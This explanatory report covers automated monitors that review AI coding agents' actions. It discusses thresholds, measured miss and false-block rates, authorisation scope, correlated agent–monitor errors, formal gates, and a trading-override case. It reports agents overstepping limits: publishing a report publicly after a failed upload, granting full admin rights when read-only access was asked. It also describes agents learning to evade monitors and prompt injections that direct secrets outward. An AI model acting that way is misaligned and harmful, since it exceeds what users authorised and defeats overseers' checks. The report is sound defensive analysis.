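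This makes Codex faster, but its safety depends more on where the sandbox's boundary is set. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI recommends allowing specific folders or commands in the sandbox. It warns against broad permissions, such as allowing every "python" command, because they can remove the boundary that Auto-review is meant to protect.

### Blocking and replanning

In the Simplex architecture, a verified backup controller takes over after a veto. The AI systems instead mostly leave the fallback to the agent, which proposes another action that may also need review.

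False blocks do much less harm when the agent can replan, because each one usually leads to a single retry. Anthropic argues that if every false block ended the session, even a low rate would be a serious problem for long tasks. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex reached an acceptable solution by itself after more than half of the denials it received. A designer can therefore use a stricter monitor than would be practical if each block interrupted a person.

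However, when an agent's first approach fails, its next one can be worse. In one session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. Nobody had vetoed the original upload, but a veto also leaves an agent with a task to finish and without its obvious method. The alternatives it proposes need at least as much scrutiny as the original.

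Replanning also gives the agent more attempts to get a harmful action past the monitor. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful proposals, and an agent keeps proposing variations on one harmful action. If the monitor's errors were independent, the chance of at least one variation getting through would be 27% after three attempts and 88% after twenty. A monitor that blocks one version will probably block similar ones, so the real chances should be lower, but they still rise with every attempt. This is a good reason to limit the number of denials an agent can receive. Anthropic describes its limit as a backstop against an agent that repeatedly pushes towards an outcome the user would not want.

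The agent's next proposal also depends on the information in the refusal. Codex receives the reviewer's rationale, and Chrome's planner receives feedback. An agent that receives only "Blocked by classifier" has to work out whether the problem was the operation, the target or the destination.

### Judging what the user authorised

An AI agent's force-push may be what the user asked for or a serious mistake, depending on what the user wrote and meant, even when the command, the files and the server are identical. By contrast, a car that cannot stop before a wall is in danger whatever its driver intended.

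Anthropic tested a version of its classifier that received only the agent's commands. This version had the lowest miss rate of those tested, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The classifier therefore has to read and interpret the user's messages.

Anthropic's instructions require the classifier to decide whether the user authorised the action itself; a link to the user's goal is not enough. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction.

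An agent may do more than the user has clearly authorised. Somebody at Anthropic asked an agent for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the account. Because the user did want the agent to grant some access, the classifier had to compare the access requested with the access the role would give, and it blocked the action.

Users can also attach conditions to permission. If a user tells the agent to wait for a review before deploying a program, the classifier should block deployment until the user lifts that condition, even if the agent concludes that the review has taken place. But the condition exists only in the conversation, and it may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule, which blocks the action before the classifier considers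 it.

Many of the classifier's mistakes concern whether the user authorised an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's consent as covering the action. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a project) but had not mentioned force-pushing. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

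Many of the rules that Anthropic has added since March spell out what consent requires. For example, before the agent puts live personal data from another system into a pull request, the user must have named both the data and the recipient. The company has also had to revise its rules on pushing code, because a definition of authorisation has to match how people actually work and give instructions. Auto mode used to block every direct push to a project's main branch. It later allowed routine ones, and now it allows pushes to almost any branch of the project the agent is working in, but checks the content for problems such as secrets.

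An authorised action can still cause harm. A developer may name five branches and tell the agent to delete them, without knowing that a colleague still needs one. The soft block would then lift, because the user has specified the action exactly. The colleague's need affects the decision only if somebody has mentioned it in the conversation or written a rule that protects the branch.

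## Setting the blocking threshold

A monitor can rarely be certain that an action is harmful. At best it estimates the probability of harm, so someone has to decide how high that probability must be before the monitor blocks the action.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, L the loss if the monitor allows a harmful action, and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing the action then has an expected cost of pL. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, because the block is a mistake only if the action was harmless. Blocking is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

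p > c/(c + L)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for classifiers in general. If a miss and a false block are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and the monitor should block many actions that are probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

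The threshold depends only on how harmful a miss is relative to a false block, so a team does not have to put a monetary value on either error. It only has to decide how many false blocks it would accept to avoid one miss. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which concerns filters that keep planted documents away from language models, treats this ratio as a governance decision. *Removable Defects* (2026) adds that the threshold has to fall as the stakes rise, so it cannot be an engineering constant. For example, deleting a customer database needs a lower threshold than deleting a scratch file.

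Under this rule, people who bear only some of the losses from errors can prefer a different threshold from the one that is best for everyone together. Suppose the loss from a miss is 99 times the loss from a false block, but the team running the agent bears only a tenth of the loss from a miss because the rest falls on colleagues or customers. The best threshold for everyone together is 1%, but the team's own best threshold is c/(c + 9.9c), or about 9%. A team that bears c and none of L will want a threshold of 100%, which means blocking only when harm is certain. A safety team that answers for every miss but bears none of the loss from delays has the opposite incentive and will want a threshold of zero.

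Many systems have a third option, asking a person to decide. Suppose asking carries a loss of 1 unit, a false block 10 and a miss 1,000, and the person always decides correctly. The monitor should then ask whenever p, the probability that the action should be blocked, is between 0.1% and 90%. The person would handle nearly every doubtful case, so the value of this option depends heavily on how reliable people are in practice.

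The probability also has to be right for the actions the monitor reviews in deployment. Suppose engineers calibrate a monitor on a test set in which half the actions are dangerous, and it gives one action a 90% chance of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. In deployment, only one action in 500 is dangerous, so the same evidence supports odds of 9 to 499, a probability of 1.8%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 2%, and the monitor should let this action through. Elkan proves the general formula for this correction.

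### Two settings of the same monitor

Anthropic published error rates for the first stage of auto mode's classifier alone and for the full two-stage pipeline. In effect, the first stage alone is a strict setting of the monitor and the full pipeline is a lenient one. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached.

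The table applies those rates to 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. That share is an assumption made for illustration.

| | Full pipeline | First stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | 0.4% | 8.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 17% | 6.6% |
| **False blocks among 9,980 harmless actions** | About 40 | About 850 |
| **Catches among 20 dangerous actions** | About 17 | About 19 |
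| **Share of vetoes that are wrong** | 71% | 98% |

The stricter setting catches about two more dangerous actions and adds about 810 false blocks. Using unrounded figures, that is roughly 390 extra false blocks for each extra catch, so the stricter setting is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 390 times as bad as a false block. This break-even ratio depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are. It falls to about 38 if 200 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, and rises to about 3,900 if only two are.

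A ratio of 390 is less extreme than it looks. If the agent spends ten seconds retrying after each false block, 390 false blocks take 65 minutes, and losing a colleague's branch could easily waste more time than that. If each false block takes two minutes of a person's time, the break-even loss is 13 hours of work.

However, false blocks also become more disruptive as blocks accumulate, because auto mode interrupts the user once a session reaches 20 blocks. At a false positive rate of 8.5%, a session would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. Even at 0.4%, there is a 55% chance of at least one false block over 200 harmless actions, if the errors are independent.

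The miss rate is much less certain than the false-block rate. The 17% figure represents about nine misses in 52 actions, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the first stage missed 1.8% and the full pipeline missed 5.7%.

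Anthropic considers 17% a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but it calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action by hand.

### How well people do the same job

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how carefully people approve actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no harmful effect.

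The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Both allowed 110. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

This is good evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard, but the size of the gap may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own database is at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study did not cover the doubtful cases that are hardest for auto mode. The comparison covers only misses, and Anthropic gave no figure for how often either side refused harmless commands in the study.

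Software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted on his blog that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work they were doing.

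#### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo retested the classifier, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks in the retest, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

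Unlike a lower threshold, better information can reduce misses without adding false blocks. But Anthropic did not report how many false blocks occurred in this test, so the improvement may have come from the classifier becoming stricter. The company warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since the test attacks were more malicious than anything its model does unprompted.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Most of that resistance came from the models, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no monitor. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the monitor seems to have stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would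 otherwise have worked. The test predates OpenAI's newer version of Auto-review.

OpenAI's own tests of Auto-review used synthetic cases. Trębacz and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The prompt-injection figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. The researchers say most of the additional misses were not serious enough to deny.

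### Why an independent test found 81% misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich, reported far worse results for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files, and it attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (a miss rate of 81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (a false positive rate of 19.8%).

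This is partly because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. They were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode normally exempts from review. In this test, some of those files recorded the state of jobs and stored data, so editing them could do the same damage as running a command. The agent edited the files because it could not find the usual command-line tool, not because it was trying to avoid review.

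The classifier did not review these 93 edits, so the 51 unsafe ones count as misses. Of the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Incomplete coverage therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the overall miss rate of 81% and Anthropic's 17%.

Most of the gap comes from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues made the requests ambiguous and placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, for example by giving the user's job and a colleague's job similar names. They describe the benchmark as a stress test and say its results are not comparable with the 17%. They also simulated the tools, tested only one agent model and used another language model to label the actions, although a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels.

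The classifier blocked more readily when the stakes were higher, as the cost rule requires. When requests moved from development systems and local branches to production systems and shared branches, false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while misses fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Lowering the threshold helps little when a monitor cannot tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

#### Rules that the user never stated

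In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on the Chinese coding agent Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Claude Code's reviewer missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. They wrongly blocked 37%, 31% and 10% of authorised actions, respectively. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

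The researchers then found that a reviewer could not have known that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions were out of scope, because each label depended on a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of earlier commands. For example, one request was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request did not specify whose files to delete.

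When the researchers added the missing rule to each request and resubmitted the same actions, both error rates fell.

| | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| **Codex** | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| **Qwen Code** | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Changing the threshold could not have done this, because it reduces one error only by increasing the other. The rules also helped the agents, none of which proposed an out-of-scope action when they reran all the tasks with the rules stated.

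The samples are small, especially for Claude Code, whose agent proposed only 24 out-of-scope actions. Its reviewer judged these actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The table's 67% is from the third run, while the first run's rate was 54%. The added rules also came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a real user's instructions would often leave something out.

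Stronger reviewing models did not solve the problem. In Codex, a stronger model missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, while the usual one missed 77. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer every request that reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the model missed only one action in 24. But false blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134, which shows why a miss rate means little without the false positive rate.

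With the rules stated, Codex still approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium-risk. It nearly always gave reasons such as the action being small or reversible. This is consistent with the cost rule, under which a small L justifies a high threshold. But a user who writes "only my own files" probably means it as a prohibition, however small the damage, so permissions of this kind need a fixed rule as well as a threshold.

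Reviewers will still disagree about some labels even with clear instructions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model judge 125 agent actions while playing different kinds of reviewer. The model called 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and 45 as the "cautious" one. A monitor's error rates on these actions would depend heavily on which reviewer had labelled them.

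### Whether to favour precision or recall

Developers often describe the choice of threshold in terms of *precision*, the share of a monitor's warnings that are correct, and *recall*, the share of real problems it catches. Recall is 100% minus the miss rate. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and reduces recall.

OpenAI prioritised precision in the model that reviews its programmers' code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that safeguards often fail because people stop using impractical ones, and that users will bypass one that is slow or noisy. A reviewer that finds fewer bugs but keeps developers' trust may therefore prevent more harm than one that finds more but gets ignored. They want the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit of a correct finding exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected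 harm from a false alarm. Inside OpenAI, 52.7% of the reviewer's comments lead the code's author to change it.

They reverse the priority during training, preferring to catch as many mistakes as possible even if that means more false alarms. At that stage, automated checks grade the model's output, and no developer is there to be frustrated by false alarms.

The argument for precision applies poorly to a monitor with a veto. If a code reviewer misses a bug, tests or colleagues may still find it, but a monitor that approves a deletion may be the last check before the data is gone. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, makes this objection because a miss is the harm that the monitor exists to prevent, while a false alarm only sends a legitimate action to a human. One of the two settings the study recommends therefore puts recall first.

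High precision is also an unreasonable demand when dangerous actions are rare. In the illustration with 20 dangerous actions in 10,000, only 29% of the actions that auto mode's full pipeline blocks are dangerous. Blocking only actions that are more likely to be harmful than harmless would mean a threshold of 50%, which is right only if missing a dangerous action does no more harm than blocking a safe one.

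But *ScopeJudge* acknowledges that sending more actions to a human has a drawback, because people tire of approving them. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 decisions and then gets steadily worse. When the monitor sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. Turan assumed the reviewer's decline and did not test it on people, but it is consistent with the behaviour of the paid testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

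Whether OpenAI's argument applies to a veto depends on how readily false blocks lead users to switch the monitor off. Suppose one false block in 1,000 leads a user to switch it off for the next 10,000 actions. In the earlier illustration, the stricter setting's 810 extra false blocks would cause about 0.8 switch-offs. Each would let through the 19 dangerous actions that the monitor would have caught, so the stricter setting would add about 15 misses to prevent two. Raising L would not make the stricter setting worthwhile, because it would increase the loss from the added misses as well as the prevented ones. If users cannot switch the monitor off, there are no added misses, and the stricter setting is again worthwhile whenever a miss is worse than about 390 false blocks.

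## What makes a monitor independent

A monitor adds little protection if it goes wrong in the same cases as the agent. How often that happens depends on what information the monitor gets, whether it is prone to the same kinds of mistakes, and whether developers have trained the agent on the monitor's verdicts.

### Information from outside the agent

Auto mode hides the agent's explanations and tool results from its classifier so that neither can sway it. The agent might write that an action is safe because "the user implicitly approved it earlier". That claim comes from the same reasoning that produced the action, so it is poor evidence that the action is safe.

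Tool results can contain prompt injections. Anthropic gives the example of a file with an instruction to send the project's secret settings to a web address "for validation". The agent may comply after reading it. The classifier sees only a command that sends secrets to an outside address, which the user never asked for, and can block it without seeing the file.

Chrome's critic does not see page content for the same reason. Parker says the critic can work with less context because it only has to approve or reject an action. The isolation is incomplete because the critic evaluates actions proposed by a planner that has read the page.

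Anthropic also tested a classifier that was given the agent's messages and the tool results. It did worse on the company's test set of overreaching actions. Anthropic thinks this is because a longer transcript is harder to read and the agent's framing has more influence on the decision. A version given only the agent's commands blocked too many legitimate actions, so the company chose to give the classifier those commands and the user's messages. It published no figures for the other versions.

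The classifier mainly loses the ability to trace where information came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the ID in a query result or made it up. Codex's reviewer can see command output, so it can often trace such an ID, but it also has to read text that the agent or an outsider wrote. A better solution is to give the monitor facts from a source the agent does not control, as Claude Code does when it checks for uncommitted work itself.

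When an agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, its instruction appears in place of the user's message in the second agent's transcript. A classifier that read only that transcript would treat the whole task as authorised by the user, including any ideas the first agent added. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, when it can still compare the task with the user's actual request.

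### Why error rates cannot simply be multiplied

Whatever misleads an agent, such as an ambiguous request, may also mislead its monitor, so multiplying their average error rates can underestimate how many dangerous actions get through. If one in 1,000 of the agent's actions is dangerous and the monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions on average, multiplying the rates gives one missed dangerous action per 10,000 actions. If the monitor misses half of the dangerous actions that this agent proposes, there is one per 2,000, five times as many.

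Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two judges are wrong together:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are independent. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both judges are wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent. This rises to 5% if the less accurate judge repeats every error of the more accurate one.

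The formula also shows that even a small correlation can greatly raise the joint failure rate when errors are rare. If the agent proposes a dangerous action at 0.1% of steps and the monitor would allow one at 10% of steps, independent errors would coincide at one step in 10,000. A correlation of only about 0.04 between them raises that rate to one in 2,000.

Such a small correlation is difficult to rule out by testing because joint failures are so rare. Butler and Finelli make this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluding that when the required failure rates are extremely low, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

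#### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers once hoped to get independent errors by having separate teams each write a version of the same program. In *N-version programming*, the versions run side by side and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will rarely be wrong.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two American universities. Each student worked alone from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

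The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. Based on the researchers' statistics, only about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some shared failures came from the same misunderstanding of the mathematics. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. The common faults the researchers analysed involved programs from both universities, so having students work at different universities had not prevented shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that testing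 may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they limited their conclusion to one small program and claimed only that extra versions may help less than the assumption of independence predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems, using models from several companies, wrote the 48 programs that passed the 200 entry tests, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

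Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they used the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle is enough. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from different agent systems.

Combining programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that one program.

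#### Shared errors between language models

Language models tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

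In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. They also had models judge each other's answers. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and those of a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own got higher marks than their accuracy explained.

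Models do not show this favouritism consistently when they judge agents. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was lenient towards a Claude agent's failures and GPT-6 Sol was lenient towards GPT-4o's, but GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, was harsher on GPT-4o. The study included only two agents, so it is hard to separate a judge's leniency towards its own model family from differences in the agents' abilities.

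Adding more monitors does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For the nine judges this gives 2.2 votes, and at that correlation no number of judges could exceed about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%.

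The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. These studies show that using a separate model is not enough to make errors independent. None of them measured how often an agent and its monitor fail together on real commands, so their correlations cannot be applied to auto mode or Auto-review.

### Training an agent on a monitor's verdicts

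Developers can use a monitor's verdicts to train the agent, for example by penalising every action the monitor blocks. The neural variant of Simplex similarly retrains the controller on the filter's interventions. This retraining is relatively safe because the filter checks each command against the safety rule itself and passes only commands that keep the machine in the safe set.

A language model that monitors an agent only estimates whether an action breaks a rule. If training penalises the agent only for actions the monitor blocks, the agent can avoid the penalty either by obeying the rule or by breaking it in ways the monitor misses. Training reinforces both, so the agent can learn to break the rule undetected without any intention to deceive.

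Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful actions, and the monitor blocks 90 and misses 10. If training eliminates exactly the 90 that were blocked, the agent is safer, but the monitor now misses every harmful action that remains. Ten still get through, but the log shows no blocks, so the problem appears solved. If training also makes the missed kinds of action more common, more harm gets through than before.

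An agent can adapt to its monitor even if developers never train it directly on the monitor's verdicts. Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on a European Commission forum, points out that people also adjust an agent's workflow in response to flags. If they keep the changes that reduce flags, they may favour behaviour that the monitor misses. The post doesn't measure how often this happens.

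As a precaution, developers can keep a second monitor, or a set of human-labelled cases, entirely out of training and use it only to test the finished agent. This means giving up useful training data. They also have to replace the test from time to time, because repeatedly choosing the version of the agent that scores best gradually fits the agent to that test too.

### Using a different model family

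In all three commercial systems, the agent and monitor come from the same company. Auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, Chrome's planner and critic are both Gemini models, and a second Codex agent reviews the first. Using another company's model as the monitor is one way to make the monitor's errors less like the agent's.

The measured benefit of using models from different families is modest. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model configurations to judge product data for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models in different families. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading them, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of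 false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Switching families can also mean accepting a less accurate monitor. Suppose an agent and a monitor from the same family each misjudge 20% of a set of difficult cases, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both would then be wrong in 9.8% of the cases. An equally accurate monitor from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, would reduce this to 8.2%. But if that monitor misjudged 25% of the cases, the figure would be 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit. A company would also have to send its users' commands to a second supplier or run another model itself.

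A monitor from a different model family cannot supply missing information either. In tests by Yang and colleagues, most of the forbidden actions broke rules that were not in the request, so any reviewer would have had to guess.

### Fixed rules and verified gates

A misleading explanation cannot change the result of a fixed rule, because the rule does not interpret language. Chrome uses such rules alongside its critic. For example, the planner could leak private information by putting it into a web address, so Chrome only lets the planner generate known, public addresses. But somebody has to anticipate each case. Anthropic acknowledges that any list of overly broad permissions for auto mode to suspend will be incomplete.

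Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain another advantage of a simple mechanism in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They consider systems with two safety channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, for example, has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one. If two complex channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, engineers cannot claim that both fail together only once in a million, because a demand that defeats one channel is probably hard for the other too.

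But if the second channel is simple enough, it may have no critical flaws. Suppose the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the simple one contains a flaw. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most 1 in 100,000. The two figures can be multiplied because whether the simple channel has a flaw does not depend on which demand arrives. Justifying the 1% is still difficult, because it takes evidence such as a formal proof. A language model that reviews actions is known to make errors, so this argument does not apply to it.

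#### A gate that counts approvals

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, propose a gate for AI agents that comes with a proof. It uses a *Petri net*, a diagram in which actions consume and produce marks. Suppose an agent may release software only after a person approves it. Each approval adds a mark, and each release uses one up:

unused approvals = initial approvals + new approvals − releases

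The gate blocks a release when no mark is left, so releases can never outnumber approvals, however persuasive the agent's requests are. The net can also represent budgets and the required order of steps.

A *supervisor* looks further ahead and refuses actions that could lead to a forbidden state through events outside its control. In the researchers' model of a release agent, an incident can freeze all releases after a rollout has begun. The software could then go live during the freeze even if the supervisor blocks every unapproved rollout. The researchers found that the rollout needs a second step that the supervisor can refuse.

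The guarantee holds for a real system under four assumptions. The net must start in a state that matches reality, it must track every relevant step correctly, its list of forbidden states must cover everything unsafe, and no action or outside event may bypass it. For example, the proof offers no protection if the software mistakes a command that deletes the production database for one that deletes a test copy.

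The gate also slows the agent down, because the agent may keep proposing actions that the gate refuses. Gu and Zhu show that the least restrictive supervisor can cause far more refusals than a stricter one. In their example, an agent tends to request deployment too early once its tests have finished. If the probability of such a request is above 43/60 (about 72%), the agent loses less time when the supervisor makes it run the security scan before the tests.

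Most importantly, the proof covers which actions occur, in what order and how often, but not what data they carry. An approved message may contain a password, and an approved release may contain malicious code. The researchers leave these cases to a separate check of each action's contents and to safeguards such as tests and human review.

#### A gate that withdraws tools

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses machine-checked proofs to address part of the problem of leaks. In one example, an agent looks up a user's account number and then summarises an email from a stranger, which may contain an instruction to send the number to an outside website. The gate prevents the leak by cutting off the agent's web access as soon as the agent reads the email.

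Dongol proves that an injection cannot leak anything the planned task would not already disclose if the gate permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof covers agents whose plan is fixed before they read such text. It also assumes that each injection triggers a single action, and that when the model follows an injection does not depend on secrets or on the gate's responses.

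Some tasks need the withdrawn tools. An agent can't answer an email it has read if the gate has removed its ability to send messages. Asking the user to approve each message can restore that ability, but the user has to approve the exact text, because the agent could use a general permission to send one message to send a different one. These approvals bring back some of the interruptions that automatic monitors were meant to avoid.

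## Overrides, bypasses and disabled monitors

A monitor can judge an action correctly and still fail to prevent harm. The operator may dismiss its warning, engineers may have disabled or delayed it, or the user may have chosen to work without it. Financial regulators, accident investigators and AI companies have documented cases of each.

### Citigroup's $444bn basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58m of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets of shares was not working, so the trader typed the order straight into the order-entry system. The trader entered 58 million in the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order was now to sell a $444bn basket of 349 stocks. The *Final Notice* (2024) from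 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes the next 15 minutes in detail.

The trader checked the size of the basket in a field that normally multiplies the number of units by the index price. That morning the price feed was down, and the system used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

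At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some were for hard blocks, which the trader could not override, but most were for soft blocks. The window offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose the first without scrolling down, which dismissed every soft block at once. One of these was a $100m limit on the whole basket. Its warning was at the bottom of the list, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's arm for supervising banks. Because of the missing price, the warning did not show the basket's size.

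The hard blocks worked as designed. They cancelled every order worth more than $2bn or covering more than 200 million shares, which removed $248bn from the basket. A final window then showed the remaining total of about $196bn, and the trader clicked "OK". The trading system rejected another $7bn because of missing data and market holidays. The other $189bn went to an algorithm that sells shares in small portions over the day.

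| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **Basket entered by mistake** | 349 | $444bn |
| **Cancelled by hard blocks** | 58 | $248bn |
| **Rejected by the trading system** | 7 | $7bn |
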